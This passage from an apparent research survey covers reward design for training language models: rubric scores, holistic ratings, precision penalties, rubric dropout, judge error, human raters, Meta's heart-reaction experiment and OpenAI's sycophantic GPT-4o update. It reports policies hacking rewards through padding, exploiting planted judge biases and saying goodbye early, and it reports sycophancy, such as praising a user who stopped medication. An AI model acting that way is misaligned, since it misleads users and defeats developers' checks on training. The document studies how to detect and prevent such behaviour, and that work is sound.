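If a prompt has no exact requirements, they drop the checks and divide by 1 + α. With α = 1, this raises the overall rating's nominal weight from a third to a half.

The researchers first measured how well each score ranked existing responses on RewardBench 2, using two different models as the judge.

| Score | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
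| Rubric only | 77.0 | 72.2 |
| Overall rating only | 80.0 | 66.3 |
| Rubric and overall rating | 84.7 | 76.5 |
| Rubric, overall rating and checks | 85.1 | 78.1 |

Combining the rubric score with the overall rating beat either one alone by more than four points with both judges. The newer judge ranked responses better without a rubric, while the older judge did better with one, which suggests that written criteria matter more when the judge is weak. On factual questions, the newer judge scored 69.4 with the rubric, 76.8 with the overall rating and 79.7 with both. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that an answer can earn a good rubric score for covering the right points even when it contains errors that the rubric doesn't catch.

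Part of the gain may come simply from having a second rating. The average of two noisy ratings is usually more accurate than either one, even if both measure the same thing, and a second rating also breaks ties between responses that meet the same criteria. The published comparison does not include an average of two independent overall ratings or of two passes over the rubric, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from this.

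In training, the overall rating made much less difference. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with several versions of the reward and averaged its scores on two tests of instruction following and one of writing. The average rose from 40.3 before training to 47.2 with the rubric alone, 47.8 with the overall rating added, and 49.9 with the checks as well. The 0.6-point gain from the overall rating is about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations. On the writing test, where a holistic score should help most, the overall rating alone scored 53.2, the rubric alone 57.9, and the combination 58.4.

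They also trained the policy with a preference reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and no rubric. This policy scored 58.7 on the writing test, as good as the combination. But it scored 56.1 on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, compared with 57.1 for the untrained model and 64.7 for the policy trained with the rubric alone. These results suggest that learned preferences and written criteria have different strengths, although the researchers did not train a policy on a mixture of the two.

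### Why the rating's weight falls to zero

The overall rating may have added little in training because the researchers phased it out:

α = 1 − step/800, with a minimum of 0

They reason that early responses to a prompt differ widely in relevance, coherence and helpfulness, so an overall rating is informative. Later responses are closer in overall quality, and the rubric and checks separate them better.

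In the warfarin example, Response A is complete but reads like a package leaflet, and it has a rubric score of 1.00. Response B is warm but incomplete and has a score of 0.65. Suppose the judge gives them overall ratings of 4 and 9 out of 10, and there are no checks. With α = 1, A's total is 0.70 and B's is 0.775, so training favours B. Under this schedule, α falls to 0.7 at step 240, where the two totals are equal, and training favours A from then on.

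The argument for the schedule is weaker than it looks, because this version of training subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A rating that barely differs between responses therefore already has little influence at any α. Lowering α would still help if the remaining differences were mostly noise. But reward hacking tends to get worse as training continues. If a policy started padding its responses at step 600, the overall rating would have only 20% of the nominal weight on a prompt without checks, and none by step 800. The researchers did not compare their schedule with a constant α, so the experiment doesn't show which works better.

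Their trained policy did not show the overall decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Three people without specialist training compared 150 pairs of responses, one from the trained policy and one from the original model, without knowing which was which. The majority preferred the trained policy on 51% of prompts and the original on 9%, and called the rest a tie. This comparison tested the complete reward, so the result could be due to the overall rating, the programmed checks or a better choice of criteria.

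### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

If padding and false claims are the main things a rubric misses, a designer might penalise them directly. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, treat the usual rubric score as coverage, the share of the desired content that a response includes. They add a measure of precision:

precision = (sentences that are both necessary and correct) / (all sentences)

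R = (1 + β²) × precision × coverage / (β² × precision + coverage)

With β = 1, the reward is the harmonic mean of coverage and precision, and a larger β favours coverage. A response with 0.9 coverage and 0.3 precision gets a reward of 0.45, while a response with 0.55 on both measures gets 0.55. A plain average would rank the first response higher, at 0.60.

An LLM judge decides which sentences are necessary by matching them to the criteria. Each criterion is worth one point, split equally among the sentences that address it. If three sentences repeat the warning about bleeding, each gets a third of a point. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit across the criteria reaches a threshold that the judge sets for the response.

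The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this reward and several alternatives, then had GPT-5.4 grade the trained models' responses to medical prompts. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-5.4, without the rubric, preferred the trained model's response over the original model's.

| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
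| Weighted sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Sum, with two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Sum, with more weight on avoiding faults | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Sum, with criteria added during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| Precision and coverage, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The weighted sum did even worse here than in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, and its responses were much longer. Adding the two general criteria to the rubric barely helped, even though they required a response with nothing unnecessary and nothing false, which is almost exactly what precision measures. Medical rubrics in this dataset have about 30 criteria on average, so two more add little weight. A long response also nearly always contains at least one unnecessary or doubtful sentence, so every response in a group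 may fail such criteria, which would leave them with no influence. This may also be why putting more weight on avoiding faults did not help much.

Asking the same two questions about each sentence, and combining the answers with coverage using the harmonic mean, raised the win rate to 44.0%. The credit system raised it further, to 68.0%. The wording of the criteria therefore mattered less than lowering the score for every superfluous or false sentence.

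For the overall-preference reward, the judge compared each response with one from the original model and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. It considered coverage, necessity and correctness but did not add up marks. This reward had an advantage in the test because the win rate measures nearly the same thing. It still finished slightly behind the reward for precision and coverage, and its policy covered less of the rubric than the other trained policies did. The order was the same on HealthBench, where the overall-preference reward had a win rate of 71.6% and the reward for precision and coverage had 74.1%. The researchers did not mix an overall preference with the weighted sum, so the experiment doesn't show how much weight the preference would need to prevent the padding.

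The method reduced coverage more in science. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, using β = 1.25 raised the win rate from 16.1% with the weighted sum to 67.1%, but lowered coverage from 64.4 to 58.9.

These win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Ryu and colleagues used the prompt from Mahmoud and colleagues' study, then repeated some comparisons with a prompt from another paper. Two variants of their method, whose medical responses averaged about 6,700 characters, won 20.7% and 14.3% of comparisons under the first prompt, but 88.6% and 65.2% under the second. Changing the instructions can therefore reverse the verdict on whether training made a policy worse. Ryu and colleagues did not report the weighted sum's results under the second prompt, so the earlier study's 78.4% preference for the original model has not been tested against this change.

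Rewarding precision discourages unhelpful content that the rubric fails to penalise, but it also discourages good content that the rubric fails to mention. A sentence counts as necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion, so a line that calms a frightened patient counts as padding unless the rubric asks for reassurance. A holistic judge could give credit for that line. Overall preferences may also be easier for a cheap judge to get right. On a sample of 40 responses, the training judge's overall preferences had a correlation of 0.85 with the majority view of three frontier models, compared with 0.72 for its marks on individual criteria and 0.53 for its direct judgments of necessity.

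### Remedies for judge error

Dropping criteria at random addresses judge error, not gaps in the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* removes a new random selection of criteria at each training step and scores all the responses to a prompt on the rest. A trick that fools the judge on one criterion then adds nothing to the score whenever that criterion is dropped.

Random removal leaves the average advantage unchanged apart from its scale, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. But it adds noise, with variance

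f × (1 − f) × sum of (weight × deviation from the group's average mark)²

where f is the share of criteria removed. Suppose two responses are both 0.2 above their group's average, one because of a single criterion and the other because of ten small advantages of 0.02. If the program removes half the criteria, the standard deviation of the noise is 0.10 for the first response and 0.03 for the second. Training should therefore reinforce broad improvement more steadily than success on one criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition and have not shown that it explains their results.

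Qwen3-8B was trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then graded by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on different prompts and rubrics. Over the last third of 600 steps, removing about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peak score rose much less, from 31.2% to 31.5% in medicine and from 67.5% to 69.8% in science. Most of the benefit was a slower decline after the peak, and in science the score still fell by 16 points, compared with 21 when all the criteria were kept. A developer who could afford to run the stronger judge at regular checkpoints would do better to stop training near the peak.

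Removing 60% of the medical criteria gave slightly worse results than removing none. A method that shifts weight toward the criteria on which responses differ most also did slightly worse, possibly because the policy is learning to exploit those criteria. Random removal also cannot add a penalty for padding to a rubric that has none. Nearly all the comparisons rest on single runs. The stronger judge also graded with rubrics, so the experiment does not establish whether people or holistic judges would have preferred the responses.

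Another approach is to detect the problem and stop training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* planted known biases in a judge to see when a policy would learn to exploit them. The training score was the ordinary judge's score plus 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing or self-praise. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It learned sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. With a bonus for self-praise, its HealthBench score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

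The researchers then gave an AI agent the training logs without telling it about the biases. By comparing early and late responses, the agent estimated when the exploitation began in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that checked one step at a time missed three of the six. The agent does not repair the reward, and the researchers tested it on only one small policy with one bias at a time.

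Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no judge. They have the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probability it assigns to that answer with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, within 100 steps of when the frontier models' rubric scores peaked. The weak judge's own score kept rising almost to the end of training.

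Both detectors take the rubric as the standard. If a policy honestly meets every criterion but its answer is three times too long, neither detector is likely to flag the problem, but a comparison of whole responses can. That comparison can stay out of the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues ran theirs on 500 prompts outside training, where the policy could not learn to exploit it. If a developer does add an overall rating to the reward, a different judge should probably provide it. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, the same model marked the criteria and gave the overall rating, so if it favoured answers that praised themselves, that bias could have raised both scores.

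## Whether the overall judgment should come from people

Lambert estimates that a language model can give an overall judgment for less than a hundredth of what a person costs. Human judgment is worth the extra money only if people notice something a language model would miss, or if their opinion matters for some reason other than accuracy. Training can also turn a mild bias in people's ratings into a strong tendency in the policy.

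### Faults that nobody listed

A person who reads a whole answer can object to things that no criterion covers, such as padding, a patronising tone, or advice that is correct but impossible to follow. This strongly supports using a holistic score but gives little reason to have people do the scoring, because the language models in Mahmoud and colleagues' study also marked down padding once they graded without a rubric. Paying people is justified only if they notice faults that LLM judges miss. Those faults most likely involve readers' own reactions, because a person knows whether they found an explanation confusing and a language model can only predict this.

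### Blind spots that models share

A developer who adds a second LLM judge from another company may still miss many of the first judge's mistakes, because models tend to make the same ones, as Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as capability rises.

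Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Rubric training often has this setup, with a large model grading a smaller one. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, warns that a judge from the same family as the policy may give high scores to clinical errors that neither model can recognise.

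Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found shared errors in rubric grading too. They tested three LLM judges and Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, on 5,003 human-labelled pairs of a response and a criterion. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent.

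Some of these "errors" may be differences in convention. On six of the seven datasets with graded scales, Jev and all the LLM judges gave lower marks than people, which could happen if the raters followed unwritten rules about leniency. A single human rating was hardly more reliable than a judge's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' agreement with the human labels averaged about 0.40 across the six datasets with several raters, while one rater's agreement with the others averaged about 0.42. The judges agreed with each other much more, at about 0.59. So although one person's opinion of one response is weak evidence, averaging several people's ratings probably removes more error than averaging those of several LLM judges.

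### What people value

For some questions, there are reasons besides accuracy to ask people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the developer's views to cases the developer has no time to judge. They may supply evidence about facts or about what the public thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how a system should behave, because they represent the wider population.

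An LLM judge can extend a developer's views if it applies the written policy consistently, as the grader in OpenAI's rule-based rewards did for refusals. It can also supply evidence if its judgments are accurate enough. But on Coyne's account, people's authority comes from who they are rather than what they know, so a model that predicted their votes perfectly would still lack it.

Coyne thinks that a lone annotator has no such authority, and that raters have it only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to follow their decisions. Contractors hired to apply a company's guidelines meet neither condition. Questions of fact, such as whether ibuprofen is risky with warfarin, are also not for the public to decide, but how bluntly to warn a patient is partly a question of values. Coyne recommends separating such dimensions and choosing suitable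 raters for each.

### A standard outside the rubric

Developers often rewrite criteria to make them clearer, which can change what the judge rewards. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) showed that reworded criteria can pass benchmark checks and still move an LLM judge away from a fixed human reference. A fixed set of human comparisons can reveal this drift if it covers the kinds of prompt used in training. A fixed set of LLM verdicts would be equally stable, but it might share the training judge's errors.

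### Where human judgment can enter

A human anchor can take several forms, which expose the policy to the raters' biases to different degrees.

| Form | What the human judgments do | How their biases reach the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Term in the sum | Train a preference model that scores every response | At every update |
| Data for fitting weights | Determine how much each criterion counts | Through the criteria that gain weight |
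| Calibration sample | Correct the LLM judge's scores | Only if the corrected scores affect training |
| Stopping rule | End training when human ratings stop improving | Through the choice of checkpoint |
| Release check | Approve or reject a finished model | Through the choice of model |

A stopping rule or a release check uses people's ratings directly, so there is no preference model for the policy to exploit. A few hundred ratings may be enough. However, neither method trains the policy. If every checkpoint gives complete but cold answers, these methods can identify the least cold one but can't make it warmer.

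A calibration sample can use the arithmetic of prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. Suppose an LLM judge gives 10,000 responses an average score of 0.80. On a separate random sample of 200, which people also rate, the judge's average is 0.78 and the people's average is 0.70. The judge is therefore about 0.08 too generous:

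corrected average = 0.80 − (0.78 − 0.70) = 0.72

The human ratings alone would give 0.70. The corrected figure is higher because the judge's scores suggest that the 200 responses were slightly worse than the rest.

The correction can also make the estimate more precise. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.20 for the judge's scores, 0.25 for the people's, and 0.15 for the difference between the two. The 95% margin of error is then about 0.021 for the corrected average and 0.035 for the human ratings alone. Without the judge, a developer would need about 540 human ratings to match the precision of the corrected average.

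A poor judge can make the estimate worse. With the same standard deviations for the two sets of scores, the corrected average would be less precise than the human ratings alone if their correlation fell below about 0.4. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe a version that limits this risk:

corrected average = 0.70 + λ × (0.80 − 0.78)

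λ determines how much the judge's scores count. With λ = 1 the result is again 0.72, and with λ = 0 it is the human average. The method still needs enough human ratings to choose λ well. The software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15, because earlier research found that the method can do worse than human ratings alone when there are very few of them.

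This corrects only the average score, not each response's reward. Subtracting 0.08 from every score would leave GRPO's advantages unchanged. If half the responses were long, the judge might have scored the short ones correctly and the long ones 0.16 too high, and training would still reward length. To correct individual rewards, a developer would need enough human ratings to estimate the judge's error for different kinds of response.

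The corrected average is more useful in a stopping rule. Suppose the judge's average later rises to 0.88. On 200 new responses, the judge's average is 0.87 and the people's is 0.66, which gives a corrected average of 0.67. Quality has fallen by 0.05 while the judge's score has risen by 0.08. If the developer had reused the old correction, the average would have appeared to rise from 0.72 to 0.80. New ratings are necessary because the method assumes that the human-rated sample represents all the responses, and training changes the responses. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) warns that the margins of error are invalid if the sample is unrepresentative.

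### Agreement and persuasion

People's choices also reward qualities that developers don't want. The best known is sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, then fitted a model to find which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

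They also tested whether people could resist a confident, well-written falsehood. Crowdworkers chose between a persuasive response that agreed with a misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. Without internet access, they usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 had itself been trained on both human and AI labels, and it chose the persuasive falsehood 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

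Newer measurements suggest that the bias depends heavily on who is choosing and what the user has claimed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each response validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved validation. The table shows how often people chose the more validating response minus how often they chose the less validating one, in percentage points.

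| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of this preference is harmless, because a response should agree with a user who is right. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is more worrying, but Community Alignment doesn't show this bias. The datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and instructions, so the table doesn't prove that recruiting more diverse raters would solve the problem.

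Replacing people with an LLM judge may not prevent inappropriate agreement either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and with matching rubrics that played those values down. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised them. They had selected values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it.

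Even a mild preference for agreement can have a large effect in training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of training in which the probability of each response changes in proportion to

e^(β × reward)

where β sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the starting model. Suppose that model agrees with a user's false belief half the time, and people prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time. A Bradley-Terry preference model would then score agreement about 0.4 points higher. If all the agreeing responses have one score and all the correcting ones another, the trained policy agrees 60% of the time with β = 1 and 88% of the time with β = 5.

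Shapira and colleagues then scored agreeing and correcting responses with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts containing a false belief. When they generated several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but a policy trained on them could still learn to agree with many false beliefs. The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief, which would require a detector that the policy can't learn to fool.

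### Preference models under training pressure

The human term in a reward is usually a preference model's prediction, so the case for including it depends partly on how well such models work in training. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared two highly ranked preference models, Skywork and ArmoRM, with checklists written by a language model for each prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two responses to each prompt, and each method picked the better one. The policy was then trained on these choices with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses and has no separate reinforcement-learning stage.

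| Source of choices | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| Checklists | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 | 37.1 |

FollowBench and InFoBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two benchmarks compare its general answers with another model's. Checklists improved every score, while both preference models made the policy worse on FollowBench. Skywork produced by far the largest gain on AlpacaEval, 11.3 points, but adjusting for length reduced this to 5.3 points, so longer answers probably account for about half of the original gain.

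The preference models had looked better before training, scoring 93.0 and 90.5 on the safety part of RewardBench, against 71.4 for checklists. Good accuracy on existing pairs of responses therefore didn't guarantee good training. Training with checklists also had a problem in early experiments, where the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. Viswanathan and colleagues then added a criterion to every checklist that required a direct, relevant response in a suitable tone. That criterion is close to an overall judgment.

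In *Chasing the Tail*, presented at ICLR 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on medical prompts and measured how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's response to one from Qwen3-8B.

| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Preference model, with added comparisons of a stronger model's responses | 30.7% | 0.303 |
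| Plain rubrics | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubrics refined with varied, excellent responses | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The preference model had a higher win rate than plain rubrics but a lower one than refined rubrics. The added comparisons raised its win rate without improving its HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the preference model learned superficial features that appeal to an LLM judge.

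Their theoretical analysis explains why a reward can work at first and fail later. As training favours high-scoring responses more strongly, mistakes in ranking the best responses matter more than mistakes in ranking poor ones. The win rate began to fall sharply after about 60 steps with plain rubrics and after about 160 with refined ones. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same pattern in preference models trained on human choices. The usual remedy is to collect new human comparisons during training, which is slow and expensive.

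These experiments are evidence against relying on a fixed preference model, but weaker evidence against relying on human judgment. In *Chasing the Tail*, GPT-4.1 labelled the comparisons, wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Neither study had people judge the responses that the policy learned from.

### Disagreement and difficult subjects

Human ratings have limits even when no preference model is used. In Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets, one rater's agreement with the others ranged from 0.29 to 0.52. Cao and colleagues' raters also often disagreed about which response was better overall.

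How a developer should handle disagreement between raters depends on why it uses human raters. If raters are extending the developer's policy, Coyne treats disagreement as noise, and the developer can overrule a rater who misapplies the policy. If raters are evidence of what the public thinks, a 60–40 split is the finding, so the preference model should learn the proportions and not just the majority's choice. If raters have authority, the choice between majority rule and another method is a question of fairness. High agreement between raters is a sensible test of quality only for the first purpose.

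Agreement among raters can also be misleading on technical subjects, because several people may find the same false explanation convincing. Using experts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. On HealthBench criteria, the average physician was only slightly more accurate than an LLM judge. Even careful raters can produce a bad reward if the developer shows them an unbalanced set of responses, as happened with the OpenAI model that refused every safe request.

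### Experts, ordinary raters and users

In the warfarin example, a pharmacist can tell whether the advice is safe. A member of the public can tell whether it is clear but may not notice a missing warning. The patient who asked knows whether the answer addressed their worry, but may click thumbs-up before taking any tablets.

Experts offer the best protection against errors that language models share, because they can recognise false claims that sound plausible. They are scarce and expensive, so their time is probably more useful for a calibration sample, a stopping rule or a release check than for labelling tens of thousands of comparisons for a preference model. However, a panel of doctors does not represent patients, and is less suited to deciding how much detail patients want.

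Ordinary raters are better placed to judge clarity, tone and community standards. If they are a representative sample, they can also have the authority that Coyne describes. But more precise developer guidelines leave raters less room for their own judgment, which strengthens the case for a cheaper LLM judge.

Users' instant reactions are plentiful and come from people with a real need, but only some users react, and they judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do, because a user with a false belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims fits this conjecture, but the overall preference for validation was slightly stronger among the crowdworkers who were only acting as users. Shapira and colleagues did not test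 the conjecture directly.

Developers have nevertheless used such reactions from users in training. OpenAI did so in the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew, and Meta did so in an experiment. Developers who keep these reactions out of the reward can still use a sudden change in them as a warning, without training the policy to seek approval.

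## What changes in a model when one weight is raised

Meta ran the clearest public test of how a single weight affects a model's behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on one signal, the "Love Reaction", a heart emoji that users can attach to the Meta AI assistant's responses. They then gave each version to a different group of real users.

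### From hearts to a training score

Users leave a heart on about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues assembled a million responses, a tenth of which had hearts, and trained a model based on Llama 3 8B to estimate the probability that a response would get one. The model's input is the response and up to ten turns of the conversation. Its training data doesn't include two answers to the same message, so the model may score an answer higher because of a heart that the user's good mood would have produced anyway. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues split up the pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data. A reward model trained on the separated responses was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on pairs.

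Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety. Meta had trained both on annotators' comparisons, and their weights stayed the same in every run.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
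| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The weights added up to more than 1 in two of the runs, so hearts made up about 9% of the total weight in the moderate version and 23% in the aggressive one.

Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test. Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million responses to about 1,097 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive one. The 95% margin of error is about plus or minus nine percentage points, so the moderate version's true gain could be from 1% to 19%. The real range is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person can send many. The aggressive version's gain is much too large to be chance.

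The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Responses had more exclamation marks, and an automated sentiment classifier rated them as more positive. Their average length changed by no more than 2%, so longer responses do not explain the increase in hearts. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which also accounted for many of the hearts in the training data.

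### Why the policy learned to say goodbye

People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Presumably the user had usually already decided to leave, and the goodbye was a polite reply. The reward model learned only that goodbyes and hearts go together, so the policy could raise its score by saying goodbye sooner.

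The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye when it made no sense. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it wished them a fantastic day and said "bye" after each message. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition from the moderate version and reported no visible reward hacking, but one of their sample responses from that version answers a greeting by saying how nice it was to chat.

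The habit also seems to have begun at the lower weight. Hearts rose roughly in proportion to the weight, by 9.7 percentage points for the first 0.1 and a further 18 for the next 0.2. The share of responses containing "bye" rose by 1.3 points for the first 0.1 but only 0.8 for the next 0.2, and follow-up questions had already halved at the first step. A developer who looked only for obvious repetition would conclude that the problem starts between 0.1 and 0.3. Three settings are too few to establish the shape of these curves, but they do show that behaviours can respond to the same weight at different rates.

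The weights also worked differently from those in the warfarin example, because each reward model had its own set of prompts. For each prompt, the policy wrote four responses, and training used the one that scored highest. Tripling every score on a prompt doesn't change which response scores highest, so the weight presumably determined how much the heart prompts contributed to training. Responses to those prompts got no helpfulness score, so a premature goodbye lost no points for being unhelpful.

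Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. They expect that a helpfulness model would give a chatbot's "bye" an acceptable score when the user is leaving but a low one when the user has just arrived. This resembles the fix that worked for short answers in NVIDIA's mathematics experiment, where the policy received the length reward only if its answer was correct. Meta has not published a test of Han and colleagues' suggestion.

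### How much helpfulness the hearts cost

The helpfulness score fell by 4% in Han and colleagues' moderate version and 16% in their aggressive one. This is hard to reconcile with their introduction, which says that hearts increased by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Later in the paper, they describe the loss as a trade-off that seems unavoidable.

The percentages are a poor guide to the size of the loss because the helpfulness model's Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would turn the 16% fall into about 2% without changing anything else. If the published averages are on the model's original scale, a typical gap of 0.25 points means annotators would prefer the baseline's response to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. For the moderate version's gap of 0.07 points, the figure is 52%. Helpfulness fell at both weights, but the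 loss at the lower weight was small.

Safety violations rose by 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points in both versions, probably because users seldom leave a heart on a refusal, even a justified one, so the reward model tends to give refusals low scores. The researchers tried filtering such cases out of the training data, but this had little effect, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead. Tripling the weight on hearts did not make safety worse, perhaps because the safety prompts had a separate reward model.

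Han and colleagues found that the heart model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. Its weight is therefore best understood as how much the designer is willing to give up for a warmer manner.

Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with user retention. New users who left hearts on a ten-percentage-point higher share of responses on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. That correlation came from models that had not been trained to earn hearts. It might not hold for a model that earns hearts by ending conversations, and the published results for the three versions don't include retention.

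All three signals in this experiment came from people. Users supplied the hearts, and paid annotators supplied the comparisons behind the other two scores. The experiment therefore weighted users' judgment against annotators' judgment and provides no evidence on how much weight human judgment should have relative to an LLM judge.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added a similar signal when it updated GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model and had hundreds of millions of users. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported, including praise for a person who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. OpenAI changed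 the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The update introduced a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes, taken together, "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

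Georgetown Law describes this as putting heavier weights on user satisfaction. That is an interpretation, since OpenAI published no weights from before or after the change. The primary signal could have lost influence even if its coefficient stayed the same, because its effective weight also depends on the other signals in the sum. For example, if it had supplied all the variance in the reward, adding an uncorrelated signal with half its weighted standard deviation would have reduced its share of the variance to 80%.

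OpenAI also did not say what the primary signal was. It could have been a preference model trained on annotators' choices, an LLM judge applying OpenAI's written guidelines, or a mixture. The lesson for other developers depends heavily on which it was. If it was an LLM judge, automated grading had been limiting the effect of a human signal, but if it was a preference model, one kind of human judgment had been limiting the effect of another, as in Meta's experiment.

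### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the evaluations required for release measured it. OpenAI decided that the positive signals from users outweighed the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

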